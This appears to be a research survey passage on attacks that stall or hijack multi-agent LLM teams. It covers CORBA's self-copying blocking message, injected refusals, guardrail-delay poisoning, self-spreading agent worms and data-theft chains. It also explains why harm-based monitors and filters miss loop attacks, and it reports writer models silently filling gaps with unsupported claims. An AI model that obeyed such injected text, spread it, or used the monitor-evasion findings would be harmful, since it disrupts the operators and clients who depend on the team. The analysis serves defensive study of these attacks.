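Work on search tools may suggest how a writer agent would respond to a researcher agent's refusal. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant passages from a database and had the search tool return a short refusal instead of irrelevant text. With the refusal, the small open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B declined to answer 97% of the time, up from 23%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 57% of the time, up from 28%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed, declining about 3% of the time. They answered correctly from memory in 39% of cases and gave a wrong or hedged answer in about 43%. A writer built on either of these two models might therefore replace the researcher's missing findings with unsupported claims, and the client would receive a finished report with no sign that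 anything had failed. A refusal from a tool may, however, affect a model differently from a refusal by another agent.

Agents in a team also fail to contribute when there is no attack. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 456 records of runs in which agents failed to communicate well. Of these, 186 fall into a category for agents that abstained, sent blank messages, repeated others or otherwise added little. The category is too broad to show how often one agent's silence led to another's.

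None of these studies tracked an ordinary refusal from agent to agent. The blocking message in CORBA spread through teams, but it included an instruction to repeat it, which an ordinary refusal lacks.

Starvation is credible even without such evidence, because it follows from how a team divides its work. It can also be hard to detect. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal reaches the developer's software as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. Unless the developer's software checks for refusals, the next agent may keep waiting.

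Injected text can stall agents even if nothing refuses. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that imitated the structure of a guardrail's own safety analysis, which made the guardrail reason at great length before giving the verdict that an agent needs in order to act. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned document also delayed the other agents, because their requests had to wait behind the slow one. In a test with a team of agents, the delay reached 148 times the normal time. A time limit on the guardrail does not solve the problem, since the operator must then either let unchecked actions through or block legitimate ones.

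### Ten agents in a line

Small refusal rates add up when each agent depends on the one before. Suppose that ten agents work in a line and each refuses 5% of the time, independently of the others. The line finishes only if all ten do their part, so the chance is

$$(1 - 0.05)^{10} = 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If each agent in a line of ten works 95% of the time, four runs in ten fail. For the line to finish 95% of the time, each agent could refuse only about once in 200 runs. Starvation alone produces this failure rate, because the first refusal stops the line whether or not the later agents would also have refused.

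The effect of a retry depends on why the agent refused:

| Arrangement | Each agent fails | Line finishes |
|---|---:|---:|
| No retry | 5% | 60% |
| One retry, all refusals random | 0.25% | 98% |
| One retry, half the refusals due to a trigger still in the context | 2.6% | 77% |
| One retry, all refusals due to such a trigger | 5% | 60% |
| Substitute model that refuses 13% of what stopped the first | 0.65% | 94% |

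A second attempt nearly always succeeds if refusals are random, but if the triggering text is still in the context, the model is likely to refuse again. Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal, and advises them to remove the turn that caused it or try another model. Removing the turn may not be enough for an agent, because its next search can fetch the page containing the text again. Restarting the whole team from saved messages can also bring the text back.

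A substitute model helps to the extent that it reacts differently to the injected text, so a second copy of the same model is little better than a retry. The 13% in the table is the highest rate at which Shafran and colleagues' optimised strings carried over to larger models. A plainly worded warning about illegal content would probably affect more models than a string tuned to one of them, so 94% is optimistic for that kind of trigger.

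The assumption of independence also fails if all ten agents read the same poisoned page. If that page appears in 5% of runs and stops every agent that reads it, the line finishes 95% of the time. But in the runs that fail, neither retrying nor substituting an agent of the same kind will help. Contagion does not make a line with no retries any less likely to finish, but it can prevent a substitute from getting the run finished, because the agents after the substitute may refuse too.

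The software can also route the work around an agent that refuses. If five of the ten agents are optional, only the other five can stop the line, and it finishes 77% of the time without retries. The result lacks whatever the skipped agents would have added. In the report team, the planner could deliver a draft that the reviewer had refused to read. An attacker who wanted an error to reach the client would then only need to make the reviewer refuse.

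## How does a blocking message spread through a whole team?

Unlike an ordinary refusal, the message in CORBA (short for "contagious recursive blocking attacks") instructs every agent that reads it to pass it on. The message is short and polite and asks for nothing harmful, so safety training does little to make a model reject it. Zhou and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in February 2025, and the final version appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

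### The formal model

The model treats the agents as nodes of the topology graph $T = (A, E)$. Let $a^t(P)$ be the response of agent $a$ to an input $P$ at turn $t$. The attacker gives the malicious message $P_m$ to an entry agent $a_b$, and the attack takes hold at turn $t_m$. The agent is blocked if

$$a_b^t(P_m) = R_m \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_m,$$

where $R_m$ is the blocking response. In CORBA this response is itself a working copy of the message, so any agent that receives the response also receives the attack.

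Under this condition, an agent that repeats the message for ten turns and then returns to its task was never blocked. Because an experiment lasts a limited number of turns, "blocked" in the results can only mean that the agent had not recovered by the end of the run.

An agent is reachable from $a_b$ if a path of edges leads to it. If $\mathcal{R}(a_b)$ is the set of reachable agents, the attack aims for

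$$\forall a_r \in \mathcal{R}(a_b)\;\; \exists\, d \ge 0: \quad a_r^{\,t_m+d}(P_m) = R_m.$$

Every agent reachable from the entry agent gives the blocking response after some finite delay $d$, and the others would be safe. If all agents obeyed immediately, the delay would equal the number of hops from the entry agent. In the report team, an attack that began with the researcher would block the writer after one hop, the reviewer after two and the planner after three.

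The condition describes the attack's goal and is not a theorem about language models. Whether it holds depends on how reliably the models obey the message and whether they ever recover.

### Why the message has to stay as well as travel

CORBA combines two properties, self-sustainment and contagion. A message is self-sustaining if the blocked agent's output returns to it as input and blocks it again on the next turn. The formal model represents this as a self-loop, an edge from the agent to itself. In a real agent, the retained history can create this loop, because the agent's last message is still in its context when it writes the next one. A message is contagious if the output also goes to a neighbour and has the same effect on that agent.

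A message that is self-sustaining but not contagious stops only one agent. The others may not get the input they need from it, but the operator can fix that by replacing the blocked agent. If a message is contagious but not self-sustaining, each agent forwards it once and goes back to work, so the team loses about one turn per agent.

When a blocking message has both properties, every agent it blocks keeps sending copies of it. An agent that ignored the first copy receives another on the next turn, and one that recovers can be blocked again by a neighbour.

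In the final version, Zhou and colleagues call this class of attack "denial of collaboration". They say it corrupts the exchanges between nodes or services, unlike denial of service, which targets them individually. The attack travels over the same connections that the team needs for its work. An operator who checks agents one at a time could miss it, because blocked agents would still answer promptly.

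### A chain and a star

Suppose that each agent obeys the message 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that the entry agent is already blocked. In a chain of six agents, the message needs five successful hops to get from the first agent to the last. On a single pass, the chance is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

In a star network, a message from one outer agent, or leaf, reaches another leaf in two hops, through the agent in the middle. If each hop succeeds with probability $0.9$, the message reaches the other leaf with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

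The chance of blocking the whole team is 0.59 in both the chain and the star, because five agents besides the entry agent have to obey in each. In the chain, an agent that ignores the message protects every agent after it. In the star, a leaf that ignores the message protects only itself, but a central agent that ignores it protects all the other leaves.

Self-sustainment changes these figures because blocked agents send the message again. If each agent obeys a copy with probability $p$ and receives $k$ copies, the message crosses $h$ hops with probability

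$$\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]^h.$$

With two copies per hop and $p = 0.9$, each hop succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of reaching the far end of the chain rises from 0.59 to 0.95, and the chance of getting from leaf to leaf rises from 0.81 to 0.98. Repetition helps even more when agents usually ignore the message:

| Chance of obeying one copy | Copies per hop | Far end of six-agent chain | Leaf to leaf in a star |
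|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

If blocked agents kept sending forever, every figure in the last two columns would approach 1. The formal condition would then hold in the long run for any $p$ above zero, but only if blocked agents never recover and each copy of the message has a new chance of success.

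The assumption that each copy of the message has a fresh chance of working is doubtful, since an agent that ignores one copy because of its role or training will probably ignore the next. If one agent in ten ignores every copy and the rest always obey, the chance of the message reaching the far end of the chain is still 0.59, however many copies the neighbours send.

### Tests by team size

In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues tested the attack in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for building agent teams. They used models that are now old: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They started the attack at a randomly chosen agent in each trial, and each figure is an average over ten trials.

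The main metric, the proportional attack success rate (P-ASR), is the share of the team's agents that are blocked. The other metric, the peak blocking turn number (PTN), is the number of turns P-ASR takes to settle at its highest value.

As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues used the repetition attack from *Breaking Agents* with an added instruction to ask the other agents to do the same. This does not ensure that the next agent receives an exact copy of the message.

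One set of tests used teams of three, five and ten agents that shared their chat history and sent messages to everyone. The averages below combine both frameworks, with and without GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Agents in team | CORBA, four models | Baseline, four models | CORBA, without GPT-3.5 Turbo | Baseline, without GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 80% | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| 5 | 72% | 74% | 83% | 75% |
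| 10 | 61% | 47% | 71% | 51% |

CORBA has no advantage in the smallest teams. Its advantage appears in larger ones, where the baseline's effect fades faster.

The share of agents blocked falls as teams grow, for example from 100% to 79% with GPT-4o-mini in AutoGen. This is partly because the metric counts the entry agent, so an attack that blocks only that agent scores 33% in a team of three and 10% in a team of ten. Leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo, and assuming the entry agent was always blocked, CORBA blocked about 75% of the other agents in teams of three, 78% in teams of five and 67% in teams of ten, a much smaller decline. The average number of blocked agents rose from 2.5 in teams of three to about 7 in teams of ten.

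Distance cannot explain the remaining decline, because every agent in these teams could read the message directly. The ordinary messages in a larger group may weaken the attack's influence on each agent, but the tests do not separate that from other causes.

CORBA peaked after an average of 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 turns in teams of three, five and ten agents. These values are the same for all four models and both frameworks, even though the share of agents blocked differs widely, so they probably reflect the order in which the agents spoke. If the attack peaked in the first turn when the entry agent spoke first and in the second turn otherwise, the average for $n$ agents would be $2 - 1/n$, or 1.67, 1.8 and 1.9. The baseline took longer in the larger teams, averaging 3.4 to 4.1 turns for ten agents.

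### Tests by topology

Another set of tests restricted which agents could write to each other. The percentages in the preprint are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which fits ten trials with six agents. The averages over the four models were:

| Topology | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the baseline | Turns to CORBA's peak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Star | 95% | 75% | 4.0 |
| Ring | 91% | 52% | 4.9 |
| Chain | 83% | 44% | 6.0 |
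| Tree | 80% | 45% | 5.8 |
| Random graph | 72% | 42% | 6.1 |

CORBA did better than the baseline for every model and shape, which is the strongest evidence that its design matters. The baseline always peaked in the first turn, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a failure to spread through the team.

Stars were the easiest to block for three of the four models, and the attack also peaked soonest in them. No agent in a star is more than two hops from any other, and the central agent takes part in every exchange. The single-pass calculation, with two-way messages, a random entry agent and a 90% obedience rate, gives an average blocked share of 82% in a six-agent chain and 87% in a star. The measured shares were 83% and 95%, so the calculation is close for the chain but too low for the star. Repeated messages through the central agent may explain the gap in the star. The close match for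 the chain does not mean that the models obeyed 90% of the time, because a lower rate with repeated sending could give the same result.

The low share in random graphs, 72%, may be partly explained by agents that the message could not reach. The final version defines these graphs as ones in which each possible connection exists with a fixed probability, independently of the others, so some may have contained agents with no path from the entry agent. If so, the 72% understates how often agents obeyed a message they did receive.

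Small differences in the table mean little because each combination of model and topology had only ten runs, and the outcomes within a run depend on each other. In trees, 57% of GPT-4's agents were blocked, compared with 85% to 92% for the other three models.

Zhou and colleagues also ran teams of six agents in free conversation, adding the open models Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1-70B and Gemma 2-27B. The attack blocked nearly all the agents within 20 turns.

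### A filter, a monitor and perplexity

Zhou and colleagues tried three common detection methods. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, used as a filter, rated the danger of the attack text from 0 to 1. It caught CORBA some of the time, but much less often than it caught the baseline attack. A monitor that read the messages inside the team intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks.

The remaining method used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

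$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Gibberish has high perplexity, but CORBA's message is ordinary English. Llama 3 8B gave it a perplexity of 1.95, compared with 1.93 for normal text and 2.03 for the baseline. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 1.743, 1.740 and 3.92.

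The perplexity result is convincing, but the monitor had the wrong instructions for this attack. Its prompt told it to keep the team from discussing violence, pornography and similar subjects and to watch for "various safety hazards". A chain of polite requests to forward a message contains none of these, so a low danger score was reasonable. The filter's prompt had the same emphasis. These tests show that filters for harmful content tend to miss the attack, but not that the attack is hard to detect.

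The attack leaves a conspicuous trace because a blocked agent, by definition, repeats its input as its output. A program could compare the two without judging whether the text is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues tested neither this kind of comparison nor a monitor that checks whether the team is making progress. An attacker could respond by varying the wording, but each variation would also have to work on the next agent.

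### How far to trust the figures

The final version gives an average blocked share of 85%, but the results in its tables average roughly 78% for the tests by team size and 83% for the tests by topology. The gap is modest, but the higher figure makes the attack look more uniform than it was.

The final version's omission of the preprint's row for GPT-3.5 Turbo matters more. With five AutoGen agents on that model, CORBA blocked 22% and the baseline 74%. Leaving out the model raises CORBA's average in the preprint's tests by team size from 71% to 79%. The row may have been dropped because GPT-3.5 Turbo was obsolete by 2026, but the final version kept other old models.

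Even without that row, CORBA did not always beat the baseline. In the preprint, the baseline blocked more agents in eight of the 24 combinations of model, framework and team size. Six of these involved GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two involved Gemini 2.0 Flash in teams of three. CORBA's advantage is well supported for larger teams and restricted topologies, but not for every setting.

The formula for the peak turn also conflicts with the results. Zhou and colleagues define the peak as the first turn in which all $n$ agents are blocked. In most settings the average blocked share was below 100%, so at least some runs never reached that point and the formula would give them no value. The accompanying description, the time taken to settle at the highest share, fits the published numbers better.

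A larger limitation is that the agents had little else to do. The experiments used AutoGen and Camel to build groups in which agents could interact freely, as in a simulated society. An agent with no deadline or assigned job may be much more likely to forward a message than the report team's writer, which has notes to turn into a draft. The results therefore measure how many agents joined in the repetition, not how much useful work a team lost.

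Zhou and colleagues also report no token counts or charges, though a short message repeated for a few turns might cost very little. They did not test whether a turn cap would have contained the attack. In free conversation the attack needed 20 turns, which is more than some operators would allow.

### Results from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the original tests on the strongest models of 2026. Two newer studies adapted CORBA to other conditions, and both found less uniform results.

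*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the topology fixed and gave the agents one of three roles written by GPT-4o, which were fact-checker, mathematician and software reviewer. Within a single topology, the attack almost always succeeded with one role and was largely ineffective with another. The ranking of the topologies also changed with the roles. These results weaken the claim in CORBA's preprint that the attack spreads across arbitrary topologies, and the 95% for stars may not carry over to a star whose agents are specialists.

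An and colleagues also tested teams on real tasks, using a broader set of disruptive attacks. One attack told agents that a malicious user had been detected and that they should refuse all instructions and issue only warnings. In teams running GPT-4o-mini with one malicious agent, the disruptive attacks succeeded in 46% to 91% of programming cases and 16% to 49% of medical ones, depending on the team's design. These figures also include attacks that misled the team without stopping it. An and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 because of the cost.

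In the other adaptation, agents were able to recover. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, placed a self-copying message in a film recommendation system with 100 agents representing users and up to 200 representing films, all running on Qwen3-235B. The message started in one film agent's memory and in the system prompts of a fixed fraction of the user agents. It spread quickly at first and then levelled off. It spread faster and reached a higher final level when users dealt with two or three films per turn instead of one, but the final level differed little between two films and three.

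These agents regularly rewrite their memories as summaries, which can remove the message, so Hu and colleagues expected lower rates than in the original study. They also measured contamination differently, recording whether the message was in an agent's memory rather than whether the agent had stopped working.

They compare the pattern to an epidemic in which patients recover but can catch the disease again. A simplified version shows what recovery does to CORBA's formal condition. Let $\rho$ be the share of agents that are blocked in a team where everyone hears everyone. If blocked agents spread the message at rate $\beta$ and recover at rate $\gamma$, then

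$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \beta\rho(1-\rho) - \gamma\rho.$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\gamma$, the blocked share settles at $1 - \gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, two-thirds of the team is blocked at any one time, though not always the same agents. If $\gamma$ is at least as large as $\beta$, the attack dies out. The share reaches 100% only when $\gamma$ is zero, which is what CORBA's definition implies. In Hu and colleagues' more detailed model, contact with clean agents speeds recovery, so extra connections can help the team recover as well as help the attack spread. A formula derived from that model predicted the severity of attacks more accurately in some cases than in others.

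The assumed obedience rate of 90% looks far too high for current models reading hostile text in a tool's reply. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), injections with a fixed goal succeeded on the first attempt in 0.8% of AgentDojo cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7% with Claude Opus 5 and none with Gemini 3.7 Flash. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a public competition. If agents obeyed 1% of the time, a message sent in ten copies per hop would have a probability of about 0.009 of getting from one leaf of a star to another, and below 0.00001 of reaching the far end of a six-agent chain.

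Those rates may be too low for messages between teammates, which agents have more reason to follow. The same models were also less resistant when the injected goal was close to the user's task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, such injections produced an incorrect result in 13.7% of cases on the first attempt and 32.4% within three attempts, close to the 36% or so expected if the attempts were independent. For Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 3.4% to 7.5%, which is proportionally further below the roughly 10% expected from independent attempts.

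Self-copying text can still spread between newer agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a six-agent programming team an idea and a strong drive to spread it. They counted another agent as infected if it promoted the idea in its own memory file. A harmful idea about AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Benign ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. CORBA's message also expresses no harmful idea, so resistance to harmful ideas may not protect a model from it.

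In the same study, however, the idea usually failed at the second hop when the infected agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent. Agents without a task or identity of their own were more susceptible, which suggests that CORBA's free-conversation tests overstate the danger to a working team. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Nobody has shown that the same warning stops a blocking message, but this would be easy to test.

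Copying errors also slow the spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured a 0.74 success rate per hop for one version of a self-spreading attack whose meaning shifted as agents passed it on. At that rate, one pass would reach the last agent in a six-agent chain 22% of the time. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants exchanged only files, and the attack degraded at each hop when the assistants had to reproduce it from memory. In larger simulations where the attacker ran an outside server that inserted a fresh copy into every file, the attack reached 60% to 80% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight hops. CORBA's message is much shorter than these attacks and probably survives paraphrase better, but no one has measured its success rate per hop on a current model.

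A team can also stall without any self-copying message. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack on a team built with CrewAI, another agent framework. An agent reading product reviews comes to a form for entering its role. A second site controlled by the attacker then uses the answer to present a false policy requiring two roles to verify the account. The agents delegate the verification to each other until they reach their step limit and the run crashes. As they summarise the policy for each other, they leave out its origin, and it begins to look like a genuine system requirement. The attack only works on a team where two agents can delegate work to each other.

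## How does blocking differ from hijacking in how it spreads and how it is noticed?

A hijacker needs an agent to do something specific, such as send out a file, while an attacker who wants to stall a team only needs its agents to leave their work undone. This makes blocking easier in some ways but usually more conspicuous, because a client who expects a report will eventually notice that it hasn't arrived.

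### What the attacker needs

To steal the client's files from the report team, an attacker needs one agent that can read the files and another that can send data out, and the messages between them must carry both the order and the data. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built such an attack on teams running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One agent read the poisoned document, another fetched records from a database, and a third wrote code to send them to an outside address. The theft failed unless all three obeyed. A scam required less, since only the last agent had to show the attacker's text to the user, but the earlier agents still had to pass it along.

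The agents with the most dangerous permissions often have no direct contact with outside text. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), Liang, Yin and colleagues therefore had their attacker question a team to learn how its agents were connected, plan a route from an exposed agent to a privileged one, and prepare text suited to the agents along the way. The attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of cases on three agent-team frameworks. Two simpler attacks, which succeeded up to 77% of the time against single agents, never got a team to take a harmful action. That contrast probably overstates the protection a team gives, because a single agent could fail the test by clicking a malicious pop-up, while a team had to do something like delete a file.

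A blocking message needs no special tool, no way to get data out and little knowledge of the task. The agent only has to be able to write to its neighbours. This is mostly an argument from how the attacks work, but An and colleagues provide some measurements. Besides disrupting teams, they tried to hijack them and steal data, again with one malicious agent per team. The average success rates for teams running GPT-4o-mini were:

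| Task | Hijacking | Data theft | Disruption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming | 74% | 71% | 75% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 42% | 57% |
| Science | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| Medicine | 22% | 23% | 27% |

Disruption had a large advantage only in mathematics. The comparison is also rough, because "disruption" includes misleading a team as well as stopping it. A language model judged whether disruption succeeded, while the other two columns depend on whether a fixed string appeared in the team's answer.

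The difference is clearer in one of the benchmark's teams, built with CAMEL, which solved only 7% of the medical questions without any attack. Hijacking never succeeded on those questions, but disruption succeeded 31% of the time. An and colleagues think the team resisted hijacking because it often could not carry out the injected instructions. Disruption also requires less precision than data theft. When the attacker tampered with messages between agents, disruption came close to complete success in some settings, while data theft failed.

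### Loops and wrong actions on older models

The most direct comparison is in *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024), which tested agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 2, all long since replaced. One injection was a command to ignore the agent's instructions and keep repeating its last action. The other was a command to perform a specific action unrelated to the agent's task. These unrelated actions were harmless, so they represent hijacking without the theft or damage that usually motivates it.

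Most of the tests used an emulator, where a language model imitated the replies of more than 300 tools. There were 144 test cases, and the results are averages over ten runs. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, agents failed 15.3% of their tasks without an attack, 26.4% with an injected wrong action and 59.4% with an injected loop. The wrong action added about 11 percentage points and the loop about 44. The preprint reported the whole failure rate as the attack's success rate, which made both attacks look stronger than they were.

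Loops raised the failure rates of the other two models by very different amounts, from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2. The success rate of over 80% that *Agents of Chaos* attributes to this study fits only some of the study's settings.

Two features of the emulator tests favoured loops over wrong actions. The researchers measured whether the agent finished its task, so a run in which it performed the wrong action and then did its job would count as a failed attack, even though a hijacker would count it as a success. They also had GPT-4 choose the wrong actions by picking the least relevant tool available. When the researchers wrote the wrong actions by hand for two working agents, the advantage of loops mostly disappeared.

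One of these agents managed a Gmail account and the other analysed spreadsheet files. Neither failed any of its tasks without an attack. Their failure rates under attack depended heavily on how the injection arrived:

| Route of the injection | Loop | Wrong action |
|---|---:|---:|
| User's instruction to the email agent | 90% | 75% |
| User's instruction to the spreadsheet agent | 85% | 90% |
| Incoming email read by the email agent | 20% | 60% |
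| File read by the spreadsheet agent | 0% | 0% |
| One email agent to another | 30% | 50% |
| Spreadsheet agent to email agent | 80% | 75% |

An outside attacker would normally have to place the injection in external content, where it was much less effective than in the user's own instruction. The spreadsheet agent ignored injections anywhere in a file, even when the file contained nothing else. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it focused on the numbers, whereas the email agent had to interpret text to act on it.

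Loops worked better than wrong actions when they were in the user's instruction to the email agent, but worse when they came in an email or from another email agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent may ignore a second-hand order to repeat previous actions, but can act at once on a specific order to send an email. An order to repeat the last action may also make little sense to an agent that did not perform it. CORBA's message avoids this problem by including the text that the next agent is to repeat.

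The high figures in the last row measure how readily the email agent trusted a compromised agent, because the attacker controlled the spreadsheet agent directly. The test showed that an agent that resists an attack itself can still deliver it to one that doesn't, but it did not show an injection travelling from a file through both agents.

### What has to survive each hop

A hijacking message may need several parts to spread through a team. Lee and Tiwari's version contained an order to override earlier instructions, tasks for agents in different roles, a running note of collected data, and an instruction to copy all of this into the next message. The attack could fail if an agent left out part of the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced more of these incomplete copies than GPT-4o, so the stronger model spread the attack more reliably once compromised.

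In teams whose agents all saw the complete message history, self-copying helped injections spread scams, malicious links and false content. It also helped with data theft in teams of three, but in larger teams a version without self-copying did about 8% better on average. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to the extra work of reproducing the text while also retrieving and passing on data. But when agents saw only part of the history, the version without self-copying struggled to get past two agents.

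A blocking message has less content that can be lost as agents pass it on than a hijacking message does. It contains no stolen records, and every agent can receive the same order whatever its role. Even a badly garbled copy could leave the next agent without usable input, although the attack would then stop spreading. These advantages are plausible, but no study has sent both kinds of message through the same team and compared how well each survived.

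The closest test is *AgentWorm*, which targeted OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. Each attack carried one of three payloads, the part that does the harm after infection. Across five models from 2025 and 2026, attacks succeeded in 69% of trials when the payload collected information about the computer, 62% when it used up computing resources, and 57% when it fetched further orders from the attacker. A trial counted as a success only if the attack stayed on the agent, ran its payload and sent itself on. A payload that denies service by using up resources can therefore spread about as well as other payloads when a hijack carries it.

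In *AgentWorm*, the route affected the attack's success more than the payload did overall, with success rates of 51% for a web link, 55% for a direct message and 82% for an installable add-on. But the payload also mattered, so the paper's conclusion that success was strictly independent of it is too strong. With GLM-5 and a direct message between agents, for example, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials when it collected information but only 16% when it fetched further orders.

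The route also affected how far the attack travelled in chains of up to five hops. Attacks through add-ons averaged 4.8 hops and those through links 4.1, because each agent passed on the same stored content. Direct messages averaged 3.0, because each agent had to write the text again. As the message passed between agents, its instructions became vaguer, and a coordinator's directive could turn into a suggestion from a peer.

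### Stopping an agent and spreading through it

An agent that stops completely sends no more messages, so its neighbours may run out of input, but they do not receive the text that stopped it. A blocking message can spread only if it keeps the agent from useful work while leaving it able to write and send messages. CORBA does this by making the blocking response a copy of the attack. A hijacked agent can keep doing its job, so it has more chances to pass the attack on, and the operator has less reason to intervene.

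A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that an affected agent contacts $c$ others per turn, each contact succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent keeps sending for $D$ turns before someone stops it. Early in the spread, when most contacts are still unaffected, it passes the attack to about

$$R = cpD$$

other agents. If an agent refuses and falls silent, $c$ is zero and so is $R$. A blocked agent that writes to three neighbours each turn, with a 50% chance of success, reaches three agents if the operator intervenes after two turns. A hijacked agent that writes to only one agent per turn, with a 20% chance of success, reaches ten if nobody notices for 50 turns. Three would be enough to stall the whole report team, but in a network of thousands the quiet attack would go further.

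Projections in *AgentWorm* for 40,000 agents also depend heavily on how fast operators respond. With five contacts per agent in each round, the infected share settled at 95% to 97% when operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, and at 37% to 58% when they cleaned half. The model assumes evenly connected agents, and real networks would probably slow the spread.

*AgentWorm* measured part of this trade-off for hijacking. When the commands that agents could run were restricted, the payload never ran, but the attack still installed itself in 75% of trials and spread in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. The paper calls infected agents that don't run the payload "asymptomatic carriers". An operator who monitored only for harmful commands would see the defence working while the attack continued to spread.

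The trade-off for blocking is still only a theoretical argument, because nobody appears to have varied how completely a message stops an agent and then measured how far the message spreads.

Hijacking can also stop a team's work. If $f_i$ is the task of agent $i$, Lee and Tiwari describe a working team of $N$ agents as a sequence of different functions,

$$f_1 \circ f_2 \circ \cdots \circ f_N(x).$$

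After infection, every agent runs the same malicious function instead of its own task, a change called "recursive collapse". The attacker can hide the infection from the user by having the last agent leave out the copying instruction. The user then sees an answer that contains a malicious link but none of the injected text that produced it.

### How long the effect lasts

In the preprint of *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a past loop attack would affect an agent's later work. They left a successful attack in the agent's memory and gave the agent ten ordinary instructions. It carried out all of them normally, and it also behaved normally when they repeated the original request without the injection. Planting false records of past confusion in the memory had no effect either.

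A test of ten instructions on old models is weak evidence that loops never last. Zhang and colleagues observed that the agent seemed to use its memory only when a task required it, so the stored attack may have had little chance to influence it. An agent whose software resends the whole conversation would be more exposed to a stored attack, as with the stored refusal string.

Hijacks can fade too. In another test by Lee and Tiwari, GPT-4o agents in a simulated town talked in pairs and retrieved three memories at a time, ranked partly by importance. When the attack text manipulated its own importance score, it reached every agent within about five turns in a town of ten and about eleven turns in a town of 50. Without this manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. Similarly, *AgentWorm* reports that Morris II, an earlier self-copying attack on email assistants, stopped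 spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned message.

The attack in *AgentWorm* lasted because it changed a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The injected text remained after five restarts in all 90 trials, including those whose payload used up computing resources. How long an attack lasts therefore seems to depend more on where its text is stored than on whether the attacker aims to block or hijack. Liang and colleagues describe denial of service in agent teams as "transient", which fits a loop that ends with the run but not a blocking instruction saved in such a file.

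### Why a test for harm misses a loop

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model at the core of an agent could recognise an attack before acting on it. They asked it whether an instruction could be harmful or violate the usage policy. Because that question favours the detection of openly harmful orders, they also tried one about whether the instruction deliberately caused a malfunction. The model judged either the attack text alone or the whole prompt, including the user's request. It detected the following shares:

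| Injection | Harm check, attack alone | Harm check, whole prompt | Malfunction check, attack alone | Malfunction check, whole prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct harm | 90% | 84% | 40% | 43% |
| Data theft | 100% | 100% | 78% | 69% |
| Loop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The harm check caught nearly all the openly harmful injections but none of the loops. A loop injection orders the agent to repeat an action that the user has already permitted, so it requests nothing dangerous. The damage comes from the number of repetitions and the work left undone, which a check of the wording alone does not measure. A monitor that Zhou and colleagues tried on CORBA had the same weakness.

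The malfunction check was better suited to detecting loops, but it caught only a fifth of them and missed many more of the harmful injections than the harm check did. It may have caught some loops when given the whole prompt because it could compare them with the user's request. An operator could run both checks, but the study reports no false-alarm rates, so their effect on ordinary work is unknown.

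The row for wrong actions shows that neither check caught any of them, although they are a mild form of hijacking. The harmful injections came from an earlier study and contained obvious requests, such as transferring all the money in an account. The test therefore measured the difference between openly harmful and harmless-looking wording. A careful hijacker could also use harmless-looking wording, so the results do not show that hijacking in general is easier to detect than blocking.

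### What the operator sees

A simple loop is much easier to find in an agent's log than a hijack, because a program can count repeated calls without judging whether the instruction behind them was harmful. A hijack may leave only one unusual call among dozens of normal ones, and the client may still receive a good report.

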